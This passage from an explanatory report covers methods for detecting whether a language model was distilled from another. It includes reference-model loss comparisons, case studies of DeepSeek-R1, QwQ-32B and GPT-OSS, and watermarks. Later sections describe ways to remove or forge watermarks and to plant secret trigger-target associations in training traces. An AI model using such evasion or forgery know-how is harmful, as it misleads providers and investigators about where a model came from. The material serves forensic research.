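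Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction, in which the suspect model reproduces a long passage of the disputed text from a short prompt. A model that had never seen the passage would almost never produce it, because so many other continuations are plausible. The passage has to be long and hard to predict, so several sentences of a meandering reasoning trace might qualify, but a standard solution to an algebra problem would not. Success would be very strong evidence that the model had seen the passage, but failure would be only weak evidence that it hadn't. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 members their attack had correctly identified. They estimated that even the easiest would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

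## Comparing a student with its own earlier version

If the developer has released an earlier version of the student, that version's loss on each candidate teacher's answers can serve as the baseline that ordinary membership inference lacks. If the loss fell much further on one candidate's answers than on the others' from the earlier version to the current one, that candidate is the most likely teacher.

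Researchers were already using a second model to correct membership scores. In *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained further models on similar data and subtracted their average score from the suspect model's, because some examples are easy for any model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this raised the AUC of a loss-based test from 0.676 to 0.731. On the related CIFAR-100, it lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.911 to 0.903.

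Using an earlier version of the student as the baseline requires no further training, but it makes the effect of distillation harder to isolate. The difference between the two versions reflects everything the developer did in between, and distillation may be only part of that.

### The method step by step

Rawat and colleagues published a distillation test based on this comparison in June 2026. It requires token probabilities from both the student and the earlier version, which serves as the reference model. It has seven steps:

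1. Choose the reference model, ideally the version from just before the suspected distillation.
2. Collect proxy prompts, which stand in for the unknown prompts that the developer sent to the teacher. Rawat and colleagues used two public sets of mathematics and reasoning questions, OpenMathInstruct-2 and s1.
3. Send the prompts to every candidate teacher and cut each reply to 2,048 tokens, so that differences in length don't give the answer away.
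4. Compute the loss on each reply under the reference model and under the student. The score is the reference model's loss minus the student's.
5. Average each candidate's scores and rank the candidates.
6. Compute the margin, which is the top candidate's score minus the runner-up's.
7. Report distillation only if the margin is significantly above a threshold calibrated on students with known teachers, and only if the same candidate wins on both prompt sets.

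Suppose there are two candidates, with these average losses:

| Candidate | Loss under the reference model | Loss under the student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Teacher B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The method ranks teacher A first, with a margin of 0.25. On a geometric average, the student gives A's tokens about 49% more probability than its earlier version did, and B's tokens only 16% more. Raw loss points to B because the student has lower loss on B's text than on A's, but the earlier version already predicted B's text well.

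The student's loss on B's text has also fallen, although the student was not trained on B's outputs. Further training on almost any competent answers makes other competent answers more probable. A fall in loss alone is therefore not a sign of distillation, and the investigator has to compare the fall across candidate teachers.

### Naming the teacher

In their controlled experiments, Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on about 1,000 answers each. The answers came from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They added Gemma-3-27B as a fourth candidate, although it had taught none of the students. The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students, while raw loss did so for two and the best text-similarity method for nine. It was still right for all 19 when the students had trained on mathematics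 and the proxy prompts were requests for code.

Rawat and colleagues also counted how often the true teacher had the highest score on an individual prompt. The p-values ran from about 10⁻⁷¹ to 10⁻¹²¹. The smallest is 0.25²⁰⁰, the probability that a given one of four candidates would score highest on all 200 prompts by chance. But a model that wasn't distilled from any of the candidates wouldn't necessarily resemble all four equally. If its later training happened to move it toward one candidate's style, that candidate could score highest on nearly every prompt. The p-values therefore rule out luck in the choice of prompts, but not a resemblance that arose without distillation.

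The method did just as well on seven public students of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made six of them, and other researchers made the seventh, s1.1-32B, by training on a dataset of R1's answers. R1 ranked first among ten candidates, including three Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and o3, for every student on both prompt sets. This test is more realistic because Rawat and colleagues didn't know which prompts DeepSeek had used. It was still easy in one respect, because the reference model was always the one the developer had started from, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the student that DeepSeek built on it. An investigator of a commercial model will seldom have such an exact baseline.

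The method failed on all seven when it had only R1's final answers, probably for two reasons. R1's replies to the OpenMathInstruct-2 questions averaged about 3,600 words with the trace and 225 without it, so removing the trace removed most of the evidence. The position of the text probably matters too, because a student that has learned to reason first will assign a low probability to a bare answer at the start of a reply, however closely the wording resembles its teacher's.

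Teachers also write differently under different instructions. Rawat and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B highly customised instructions, known to change its style considerably, and trained four students on its answers. When the candidate teachers replied under default instructions, the method identified the right teacher for only two of the four students. Rawat and colleagues then put a few of the student's own answers before each prompt so that every candidate would imitate the student's format, which raised the number to three. A company that collects answers on a large scale is quite likely to use its own instructions, so investigators are likely to meet this problem.

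The choice of reference model can reverse the result. For students built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the method worked when the reference was that same model or the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It failed for the student of GPT-OSS-120B when the reference was a "base" Llama, one not yet trained to follow instructions. The fall in loss then included the effect of Meta's instruction training, which probably outweighed the effect of the teacher. For the student of Llama-3.3-70B, the method worked even with base references, perhaps because Meta's training and the teacher had similar effects.

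The comparison may still work for an investigator who lacks token probabilities. Rawat and colleagues measured how many word sequences the R1 students' replies shared with each candidate's. This overlap alone identified R1 in 33% of cases. Subtracting the reference model's overlap with the same candidate raised that to 100%, although R1's lead was much narrower than with token probabilities. Correcting for the student's starting point seems to matter at least as much as the choice of score.

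### Deciding whether distillation took place

A ranking always puts some candidate first, so detection depends on the margin. To find out how large a margin should count, Rawat and colleagues tested each of the 19 students on both prompt sets, once with the true teacher among the candidates and once without, for a total of 76 cases. The best single threshold, a margin of 0.067, was right in 65 of them (85.5%). The same threshold was right in 15 of 28 cases built from the seven R1 students (53.6%), hardly better than chance.

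Even the 85.5% overstates the threshold's accuracy, because they chose the threshold to fit the same 76 cases. When they instead held back one of the four small models at a time, along with all the students built on it, the threshold chosen from the other cases was right in 63 of 76 (83%). When they held back all the students of one teacher at a time, it was right in 46 of 76 (61%).

The full detection test is stricter because it requires a significant margin on both prompt sets. The table shows how many students the test detected when the list included the true teacher, and how often it identified another model as the teacher when the list did not.

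| True teacher | Students | Detected | False calls, threshold set without that student | False calls, threshold set without that teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The size of the margin depends far more on the teacher than on the student. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B write out reasoning traces, which are very different from what the small models wrote before, so training on them greatly changes the loss. Llama-3.3-70B writes ordinary answers, and six of its seven students had margins too small to pass the threshold. Including Llama's students in the calibration lowers the threshold, which allows false positives among the reasoning models' students. Rawat and colleagues consider this explanation only suggestive because they had just three teachers.

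When the true teacher was left out of both the list of candidates and the calibration, the method wrongly named a teacher for five of 19 students. This is the most worrying result for anyone accused. A provider may suspect a developer whose model in fact learned from a different company's model, and if the provider doesn't know about that other model, it will make the same omissions.

A threshold fitted to six of the seven R1 students and applied to the remaining one was right in 26 of 28 cases. The full test detected six of the seven students and named no teacher when R1 was removed from the candidate list. It missed s1.1-32B because R1, although ranked first on both prompt sets, had a margin of 0.105 on one of them, below the threshold of 0.176. Since R1 taught all seven students, these cases can't show how well the threshold would work for a teacher not used to fit it.

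None of these tests included a student without a teacher, so the false calls show only how often the method picks the wrong teacher for a distilled model. Proof depends just as much on how often the method would wrongly identify a teacher for a model trained only on human writing or on outputs from the developer's own model, which these tests didn't measure.

### A sign of o1 in special characters

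OpenAI hides o1's reasoning traces and gives users only a summary, so a method that relies on traces will tend to understate o1's influence. Rawat and colleagues propose a second test, which uses the special characters in text from o1 and its successor o3 and applies only to those two models.

Plain English text needs only the 128 characters of the old ASCII standard. Unicode adds bullets, mathematical symbols and most of the world's scripts. Rawat and colleagues copied each o1 reply and replaced every non-ASCII character in the copy with its code, so that "•" became "\u2022". They then measured how much lower the student's loss was than the reference model's on each version. A difference of 0.30 on the original and 0.24 on the coded copy would give a gap of 0.06. A student that has learned o1's habits with these characters should show a positive gap.

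Researchers trained four small models on o1's answers to 1,000 questions and compared them with nine Google and Meta models that they did not expect to have learned from o1 or o3. They used 100 prompts for each model.

| Model tested | Reference model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four students of o1 | The same models before training | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.037 |
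| Gemma-3-27B, two versions | Matching versions of Gemma-2-27B | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | Gemma-7B | 0.002 |
| Four Llama models | Their predecessors | −0.008 to 0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Gemma-1.1-7B, instruction-tuned | −0.073 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.937 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.321 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | 0.831 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-2 XL | 0.510 |

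All four o1 students had gaps significantly above zero, but so did all three Gemma 3 controls. The p-value for Gemma-3-12B was 5 × 10⁻¹¹. A significant gap alone is therefore not evidence that a model was distilled from o1, so Rawat and colleagues rely on the size of the gap. The smallest gap among the students was about 50% larger than the largest among the controls.

That separation is less reliable than it looks. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B has a gap of −0.073, as far from zero as any o1 student's. Ordinary changes between two generations of a model can evidently shift the gap that much, though in this case they shifted it in the opposite direction. The gap also depends on how well each model handles the codes, which appear mainly in computer files. A new model trained on more code than its predecessor might differ from it on the coded copies for reasons unrelated to o1. Rawat and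 colleagues call the test a cue, not standalone evidence.

### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied their methods to three cases in which nobody outside the developer knows the answer. They warn that they validated the method on students with a single teacher and supervised fine-tuning as the last stage, whereas commercial models may have several teachers at several stages. They present all three results as preliminary and insufficient for a conclusion.

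Alibaba's QwQ-32B is the most persuasive case. Alibaba had released a preview of the model, which serves as a close reference. Between the preview and the final version, the model's loss fell most on DeepSeek-R1's text, by a clear margin on both prompt sets. The dates also fit: the preview came out in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and the final QwQ-32B in March 2025. But training on the outputs of another model that had learned from R1 could have produced the same result.

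For DeepSeek-R1, the candidates near the top were o1 and the QwQ preview, and the character gap was 0.937. That is more than ten times the gap of any known o1 student, which may be more reason for doubt than for confidence. The reference, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, is much smaller and older than R1 and is not the model that DeepSeek trained further to make it. The comparison therefore includes nearly everything that DeepSeek changed over several generations. However a model learned to reason at length, it might come to resemble the reasoning models on the list more than the others.

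Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's researchers denied the charge to the referees of their *Nature* paper on R1. They said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had trained on web text, which would have included AI-written material. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not be completely sure the denial was true, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without such examples. The recipe is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards the correct ones. The charge and the denial could both be partly right, because o1's text on the web could have left some trace in R1 without DeepSeek deliberately collecting it.

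GPT-OSS has no suitable earlier version, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model, as the reference. DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, while o1 ranked low, possibly because its traces were missing. The character gaps were large, but for GPT-OSS-120B, replacing GPT-2 XL with GPT-OSS-20B cut the gap from 0.831 to 0.321. Much of the result therefore depends on the choice of reference. Part of the drop may also come from habits that the two GPT-OSS models share.

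A resemblance between GPT-OSS and o1 would be neither surprising nor improper, because OpenAI made both. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the GPT-OSS models were trained with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those used for o3, and that this gave them a personality like ChatGPT's. If this is right, models can resemble each other because one developer trained them in similar ways, even if neither learned from the other's outputs. The card also gives the models' knowledge cutoff as June 2024, seven months before R1's release. Any R1 text would therefore most likely have entered at a later stage of training, and the card doesn't mention any such text.

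One of the paper's authors is affiliated with OpenAI, and gifts from OpenAI, Apple and the research institute Ai2 supported the work. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, so it has an interest in the finding about R1. This doesn't invalidate the measurements, and the paper also reports results about OpenAI's own models that are awkward for the company. But DeepSeek would raise the connection in a dispute, and a replication by researchers without ties to either company would be more convincing.

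### Baselines other than an earlier version

If the student has no usable earlier version, the investigator can compare it with models that she trains herself. Chen and Du, whose 50 distilled and 50 clean models supplied an earlier example, use both groups as baselines, question by question. Suppose that on one question the teacher's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.80 under the distilled models and −1.10 under the clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in each group. A suspect at −0.90 is closer to the distilled group. With bell-shaped distributions, the log of the likelihood ratio is

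((−0.90 + 1.10)² − (−0.90 + 0.80)²) / (2 × 0.20²) = (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.08 = 0.375

so the result is about 1.5 times as probable for a distilled model as for a clean one. They add up this figure over 500 questions and compare the total with the totals of the clean models.

Most of the method's accuracy comes from adding up scores across questions. On single questions, the log-probability had an AUC of 0.672 and detected only 8.6% of distilled cases at a 5% false positive rate. The totals separated the two groups completely, even with a cruder score, the share of positions at which the student's most probable token is the one the teacher wrote.

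Chen and Du also trained suspects on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. The totals fell when the teacher wrote the paraphrases and fell further when a Mistral model did. These suspects' totals were between those of the two groups, but the test still flagged all of them at the 5% level. This experiment had only 20 models in each group, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, just under 5%. Rawat and colleagues leave open which model their method would identify if one model wrote the data and another reworded it.

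This approach still requires knowing the suspect's training recipe and having the resources to repeat the training runs. It also requires questions from the suspect's training data. The teacher's provider may have these questions in its records.

A second option is to reverse the comparison and measure the probability the teacher assigns to the student's replies. This suits a provider that suspects a closed model, because it needs the teacher's token probabilities but only text from the suspect. The measure is unreliable by itself. In controlled experiments by Rawat and colleagues, it always identified the teacher when that was Llama-3.3-70B but never when it was GPT-OSS-120B. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* adds a baseline in DistillTrace, a method for models that take both images and text. DistillTrace gives the same questions to the suspect and four unrelated models,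 then tests whether the teacher consistently assigns higher probability to the suspect's replies than to the others'.

On 64 students of four teachers, DistillTrace had an AUC of 0.85 with 200 questions. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 33% of the students. Seven fingerprinting methods designed to find copied weights did no better than chance on the same students. Querying the suspect costs only about $0.57 in fees. But at the same false positive rate, DistillTrace's detection rate fell to 12% when the suspect had a system prompt and to 10% when its sampling settings changed. An outsider can't control either of these in a commercial service.

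A third approach needs no baseline. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers and image generators. They had the student's weights and could query the candidate teachers. For classifiers, they trained a separate network to generate images that the student classified confidently. They then showed these images to the student and every candidate, and picked the candidate whose outputs were closest to the student's. With 50 generated images, they identified the right teacher out of four for 87% of students on CIFAR-10. With 100 images, they identified the right teacher for 75% of students on the larger ImageNet dataset, choosing among three candidates.

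The test on image generators used ten public students of three teachers and gave every model an empty prompt. With 50 images per model, it ranked the right teacher first each time. It also classified 30 pairs of student and teacher, ten true and 20 false, by whether the student was distilled from that teacher. Accuracy was 86% with 50 images and 80% with 100. Calling every pair unrelated would have given 67%, so the test is useful but much weaker than the perfect rankings suggest.

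Direct comparison works here partly because distillation of image models often trains the student to match the teacher's outputs closely. Shi and colleagues varied the weight that training gave to the teacher's outputs relative to the correct labels. When the teacher had less than half the weight, the student's outputs could be as close to an independently trained model's as to its teacher's, and the method failed. Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work. A language model that learned from a teacher's text in one of many training stages may well resemble those weakly taught students.

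### Tracing single sentences

All these methods give one figure per model. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, instead examine a distilled student's reply sentence by sentence. For each sentence, they compute the average probability per token under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. They then sort the sentences into four classes. The probabilities in the table are invented, and differences of 0.1 or less count as small.

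| Class | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.65 | The student learned it mainly from the teacher |
| Student | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.65 | The student kept its old habit |
| Shared | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | Both models already wrote this way |
| Boosted | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.80 | Both could write it, and distillation made it more likely |

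Liu and colleagues applied this method to two small students of DeepSeek-R1 models and to a third, LIMO-v2, which had several teachers. On questions from a mathematics contest and a graduate-level science test, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the students' writing on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of a reply, where the student analyses the question and plans its work. An investigator might therefore find the most evidence of a teacher at the start of a reasoning trace.

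Boosted sentences complicate the idea that a student's changes come from its teacher. The student becomes much more likely to produce these sentences after training, but before training it was already about as likely to produce them as the teacher was. Training on a different teacher with similar tendencies might have had the same effect. In a test for distillation, a fall in loss on such sentences would be some evidence that a candidate was the teacher, but it could also fit other candidates.

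Liu and colleagues developed the method to study how distillation works and to choose better training data, so they assume that the teacher is already known. The method puts a sentence in the "teacher" class when the teacher assigns it a much higher probability than the original student did, but other strong models might assign it a similar probability. To use the method as evidence, an investigator would have to repeat it with other candidate teachers and with students that were never trained on the suspected teacher's outputs. Liu and colleagues report no false positive rate for that use.

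## Watermarks and other marks planted in the teacher's outputs

The tests described so far look for traces that a teacher leaves by accident, so the investigator has to estimate how often an innocent model would show the same traces. A provider can avoid much of this difficulty by planting a random mark in the teacher's answers before anyone collects them, because it can then calculate how often an innocent model would match the mark by chance. Zhang and colleagues' test with 100 versions of one text works the same way. A watermark puts such a mark in everything the teacher writes, and the provider doesn't need to know which answers were used to train the student.

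### How a keyed watermark reaches the student

In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 2023 design, the provider holds a secret key, a long random number. Before the teacher writes each token, the software combines the key with the last few tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into favoured and unfavoured tokens. It then adds a fixed amount to the favoured tokens' scores before the softmax. Adding 3, for example, makes a favoured token about 20 times as likely relative to an unfavoured one. If "sharply" and "steeply" each have a 50% probability after "prices rose", and the key favours only "sharply", adding 3 raises the probability of "sharply" to 95%. The watermark has little effect when the teacher is nearly certain of the next token.

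The split is different after "prices fell", and "steeply" may be the favoured word. The text looks like ordinary prose to readers, but anyone with the key can recompute every split and count the favoured tokens.

A student trained on enough of this text picks up some of the preferences and writes "prices rose sharply" a little more often than it otherwise would. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) named this inheritance "radioactivity" and introduced tests for it. The inherited preference is much weaker than the teacher's, and it exists only for word combinations that were common in the training data. The provider therefore has to score far more text to detect the preference in the student than in the teacher.

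### A test with a known false positive rate

Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary at every position, and the provider scores 10,000 tokens from the suspect, each following a different context. An innocent model should produce about 5,000 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. If the suspect produces 5,200, the result is

z = (5,200 − 5,000) / 50 = 4

standard deviations above expectation. An innocent model would score that high about once in 32,000 tests. The preference itself is slight, at 52% instead of 50%, and with only 1,000 tokens the same share would give a z of 1.3, which is unremarkable.

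The expected count of 5,000 doesn't depend on any assumption about the suspect. The provider drew the key without reference to the suspect, so if the suspect is innocent, the key had an even chance of favouring whatever word it chooses after "prices rose". This holds even if the suspect writes much like the teacher, trained on the same websites or learned from a different teacher. Membership inference has no such baseline. An examiner can check the calculation by scoring the same tokens with 999 fresh keys. If the suspect is innocent, the real key is no more likely than any other to give the highest count.

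*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models that return probabilities and for models that return only text. It uses a more cautious formula for the p-value, exp(−2n(g − γ)²), where n is the number of scored tokens, g the observed share of favoured tokens and γ the expected share. In the example, this formula gives exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. In the paper's test of 100 students trained on unmarked answers, the share of false alarms never exceeded the p-value used as the threshold.

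The guarantee depends on three conditions. The first is that no context counts twice. If the suspect model writes the same phrase 400 times and the key favours its last word, that phrase alone raises the count of favoured tokens 200 above the expected number, which is enough for a z of 4. The key had an even chance of favouring that word, so the actual false positive rate would be close to one half. Contexts that the model could have copied from a marked prompt must not count either. Sander and colleagues gave marked prompts to models that had never trained on marked text and scored each combination of context and token only once, yet the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰. When they also skipped contexts that appeared in the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected without such training.

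The provider must also fix the key before it sees the suspect's text. Someone who tried 32,000 keys afterward would expect to find one with a z-score of at least 4 by chance. A provider can show that it didn't do this by depositing an encrypted copy of the key with a third party before deploying the teacher.

Finally, the provider must report every test it runs, or correct for the number of tests. Sander and colleagues trained a student on marked English text and prompted it in several languages. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but about 0.008 in the language with the weakest evidence. They recommend combining the results for all languages into a single p-value, which removes the temptation to report only the best one.

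### How much of the mark survives

Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, then trained the older Llama-1-7B on datasets in which 0 to 100% of the material was watermarked. With access to the student's probabilities but no record of its training texts, they got p-values below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the material was marked. With only the student's text replies, they needed about 10% and some 10,000 queries. A provider that has kept all the answers it sent to the student's developer can detect a much smaller share of marked material, because it can test exactly the contexts the student saw. With 1% marked, p-values were below 10⁻³⁰ from probabilities and below 10⁻¹⁰ from text.

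Further training weakens the mark but may not erase it. After a second round of fine-tuning on human-written conversations, the p-value for a student trained on 10% marked data rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

The developers of those students did not try to hide anything. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the watermark remains when a developer does try. They trained Llama-7b on 200,000 watermarked answers from GLM-4-9b-chat, using Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark and SynthID-Text, which Google has built into its Gemini chatbots. The table gives the median p-values for tests on 30,000 tokens when the split depends on one preceding token, and on a million tokens when it depends on two.

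| Watermark | Preceding tokens | Unmarked data | Marked data | Marked data, reworded | Two countermeasures aimed at the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer | 1 | 0.36 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 and 0.012 |
| Kirchenbauer | 2 | 0.48 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 and 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text | 1 | 0.31 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 and 0.044 |
| SynthID-Text | 2 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 and 0.99 |

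The number of preceding tokens a watermark uses matters as much as the countermeasures. With two preceding tokens, the student showed no trace of SynthID-Text even though nobody had tried to remove it, and with three, it showed no trace of either watermark. Longer contexts recur less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn which tokens the key makes more likely after each one. Students may therefore not inherit a watermark designed to identify AI-written text.

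The 0.99 for unmarked data in the last row is odd, since the median for an innocent student should be near 0.5. This suggests that the test was badly calibrated in that setting, perhaps because contexts repeated. The error happened to favour the student, but with another key it might have produced a false alarm.

Pan and colleagues conclude that both targeted countermeasures remove the watermark completely, and that one does so without making the student less capable. Their figures leave some doubt about whether that one removes the watermark completely. In the test on the Kirchenbauer watermark with one preceding token, the p-value fell from 0.099 with 10,000 tokens to 0.034 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000, so a longer test might still have detected the mark. Even so, a developer who expects a watermark can evidently weaken it a great deal, so failure to detect one is poor evidence that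 no distillation took place.

### Watermarks designed to be inherited

An ordinary watermark raises every favoured token's score by the same amount, including tokens so unlikely that the student will hardly ever see them. Xu and colleagues instead choose the changes that should teach the student most. Their method, which they call a fingerprint although it is a watermark in the sense used here, consults a small stand-in for the unknown student. If the stand-in gives token t the probability qₜ, and the favoured tokens have a total probability of L, the method changes the teacher's score for t in proportion to

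qₜ × (1 − L) if the key favours t, and −qₜ × L if it doesn't.

Suppose there are four possible words after "prices rose":

| Word | Stand-in's probability | Favoured? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| sharply | 0.50 | Yes | +0.225 |
| steeply | 0.30 | No | −0.165 |
| again | 0.15 | No | −0.083 |
| vertically | 0.05 | Yes | +0.023 |

L is 0.55 here. "Sharply" gets ten times the increase of "vertically". An ordinary watermark would raise both words equally and would produce strange sentences more often for the same effect on the student. The provider sets the strength by multiplying all the changes by a common factor.

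Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of watermark on school mathematics problems, at strengths that left the teacher about equally accurate. They had only text replies from the students, and the students came from a different model family than the stand-in. At a threshold that flagged none of 100 unmarked students, their watermark identified 55 of 100 marked students, and the ordinary one identified 24. The true false positive rate could still be about 3%, so a positive result from their watermark has a likelihood ratio of at least 18 or so. At this strength, the teacher solved only 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting.

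A provider can also put the mark into the teacher's weights, so that it survives even if someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) did this for mixture-of-experts models by training three secretly chosen parts, or experts, to favour a secret quarter of the vocabulary. It then distilled two marked teachers, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, into Llama-3-8B, which has no experts. The detector flagged 79.2% of the texts from OLMoE's students and 81.1% of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% when the same teachers were unmarked.

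These controls are better than most because they learned from the same teachers on the same prompts and differ only in the mark, so general resemblance to the teacher can't explain the gap. But the percentages are shares of texts, not of models. A likelihood ratio of about 60 for one text can't be multiplied across many texts from one student, because the student's habits affect all of them.

The score's distribution for innocent models is also no longer fully known, because the list of favoured tokens is the same in every context. An innocent model that happens to use those tokens often will score high repeatedly. For this reason, te Lintelo and colleagues don't treat their score as a p-value, and set the threshold using four kinds of innocent text. When they had innocent models always choose the most probable token, the false positive rate reached 5.5%. An outsider may not know whether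 a commercial service chooses tokens that way. Across eight teachers, the mark lowered benchmark accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average, but raised the perplexity of the teacher's text by 14%.

How the student learns also affects how much of a mark it inherits. In one small trial, independent researchers altered Qwen2.5-7B so that activity in certain neurons shifted the probabilities of 256 randomly chosen tokens in a secret pattern. The signature was clear in a smaller Qwen student trained on the teacher's full token probabilities. In a student trained on text alone, as a competitor's normally would be, the test for it gave a p-value of 0.012, or 0.035 after a correction for what the unmarked teacher would have shown, and neither figure met the researchers' threshold.

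### Planted habits, sentence patterns and facts

Rewording changes individual tokens, so some researchers plant marks in the teacher's behavior or the meaning of its outputs. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, gave Llama-3.3-70B a hidden instruction to end its answers with a question about the user's situation. They trained 63 small students from three model families under various conditions and had another model judge whether each reply contained such a question.

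| Model | No marked answers | About a fifth marked | All marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.2% | 17.9% | 90.9% |
| Gemma students | 0.0% | 15.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo students | 0.7% | 32.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen students | 1.7% | 16.0% | 41.1% |

Twenty volunteers' ratings of conversations with and without such marks differed by at most 0.2 on a five-point scale. But the low rates in the first column are of little use in a real dispute. Yang and colleagues chose students that nobody had yet trained as assistants, because assistants may already ask such questions. A commercial chatbot that ends its answers with a question could have learned to do so almost anywhere. The mark also has no random key. A provider could add one by choosing 50 of 100 topics at random and having the teacher ask its question only on those. It could then check whether the suspect asks more often on those topics than on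 the others.

*The Shape of Ownership* describes a less conspicuous mark called PROSE. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the Sun and colleagues cited for the style classifier) trained a teacher to end its mathematics answers with a sentence in one of four grammatical structures. The wording can vary within each structure, and one example is "The result comes to 42 after the values are added." They then trained a student on 1,000 of the teacher's answers, varying how many of the questions were mathematical. When none were, the student didn't inherit the mark. When 50 (5%) were, it used one of the structures in 57 of 100 test replies, and with larger shares it did so in about 90.

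Five rival fingerprints failed at every share. Most of them rely on secret questions with unusual answers. These reveal a copied model but are of little use for detecting distillation, because a customer who doesn't ask the secret question won't receive its answer, so the answer can't enter the student's training data.

PROSE flags a model if at least 22 of its 100 replies match. The threshold comes from three unmarked models, none of which produced a match in 100 replies. Each result is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.95% per reply, so the calculation allows for 2.95 chance matches and adds √(50 × ln 1,000) = 18.6 as a safety margin. This should keep the false positive rate below 0.1%, but only if every innocent model stays under 2.95%. Testing three models from two families can't establish that, and a model that often ends replies with "the result comes to" would be flagged even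 if its developer hadn't copied anything.

A provider can plant an association in the teacher's outputs that a model trained on them may learn. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), a second model rewrites the teacher's reasoning traces to link a secret trigger to a secret target, while keeping the final answers correct. The provider later gives the suspect model the trigger and checks whether it produces the target. The paper reports reliable detection from a few queries, with essentially no false alarms.

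The false positive rate of such a mark can also be calculated. Suppose a provider plants five associations and draws each target at random from 100 possibilities. A model that wasn't trained on the provider's outputs has a 1% chance of matching each target, whatever it answers, and would match three or more about once in 100,000 tests. This calculation no longer holds if the associations spread to other websites, where a model could learn them without distillation. If a planted association is false, customers may also believe it.

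### Quality, forgery and the public web

A student can learn only a pattern that repeats, and a repeating pattern changes the teacher's outputs. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) shows this trade-off in models that control robots. Students didn't inherit a mark that left the overall distribution of the teacher's movements unchanged (AUCs of about 0.5, or chance). They did inherit one that introduced a small repeatable bias (AUCs of 0.74 to 0.87).

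Xu and colleagues expect providers to avoid affecting ordinary customers' answers by marking only the answers to requests that look like distillation. A US government advisory similarly recommends altering replies to suspected distillers. But the developer may also use accounts that the provider doesn't suspect, which would lower the marked share of the student's data and weaken the test.

Marks can also be forged. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) showed that an outsider can make an unrelated model write text carrying a teacher's watermark, so that the provider's detector attributes the text to the wrong model. A student trained on such text could inherit the mark even if its developer never used the teacher. A defendant might also ask whether the provider planted marked text where the defendant would collect it. Dated records of the key and of the answers the provider sent would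 help settle such questions.

A provider that starts marking its answers today gains no evidence about models trained earlier. Those models are still useful as controls because they can't have learned the mark. Their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a cluster of low ones would reveal a fault in the test.

The most serious problem is that customers publish a popular teacher's answers on the web, where they can end up in other models' training data. The test's null hypothesis is that the suspect's outputs are independent of the watermark key, and this is false for a model that absorbed marked text from web pages. Such a model could have a tiny p-value even if its developer never prompted the teacher. The p-value would be correct, but it would establish only that marked text reached the student. A provider that marks all its outputs would have to show that the watermark's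 trace is much stronger in the suspect than in other models trained on the web at about the same time.

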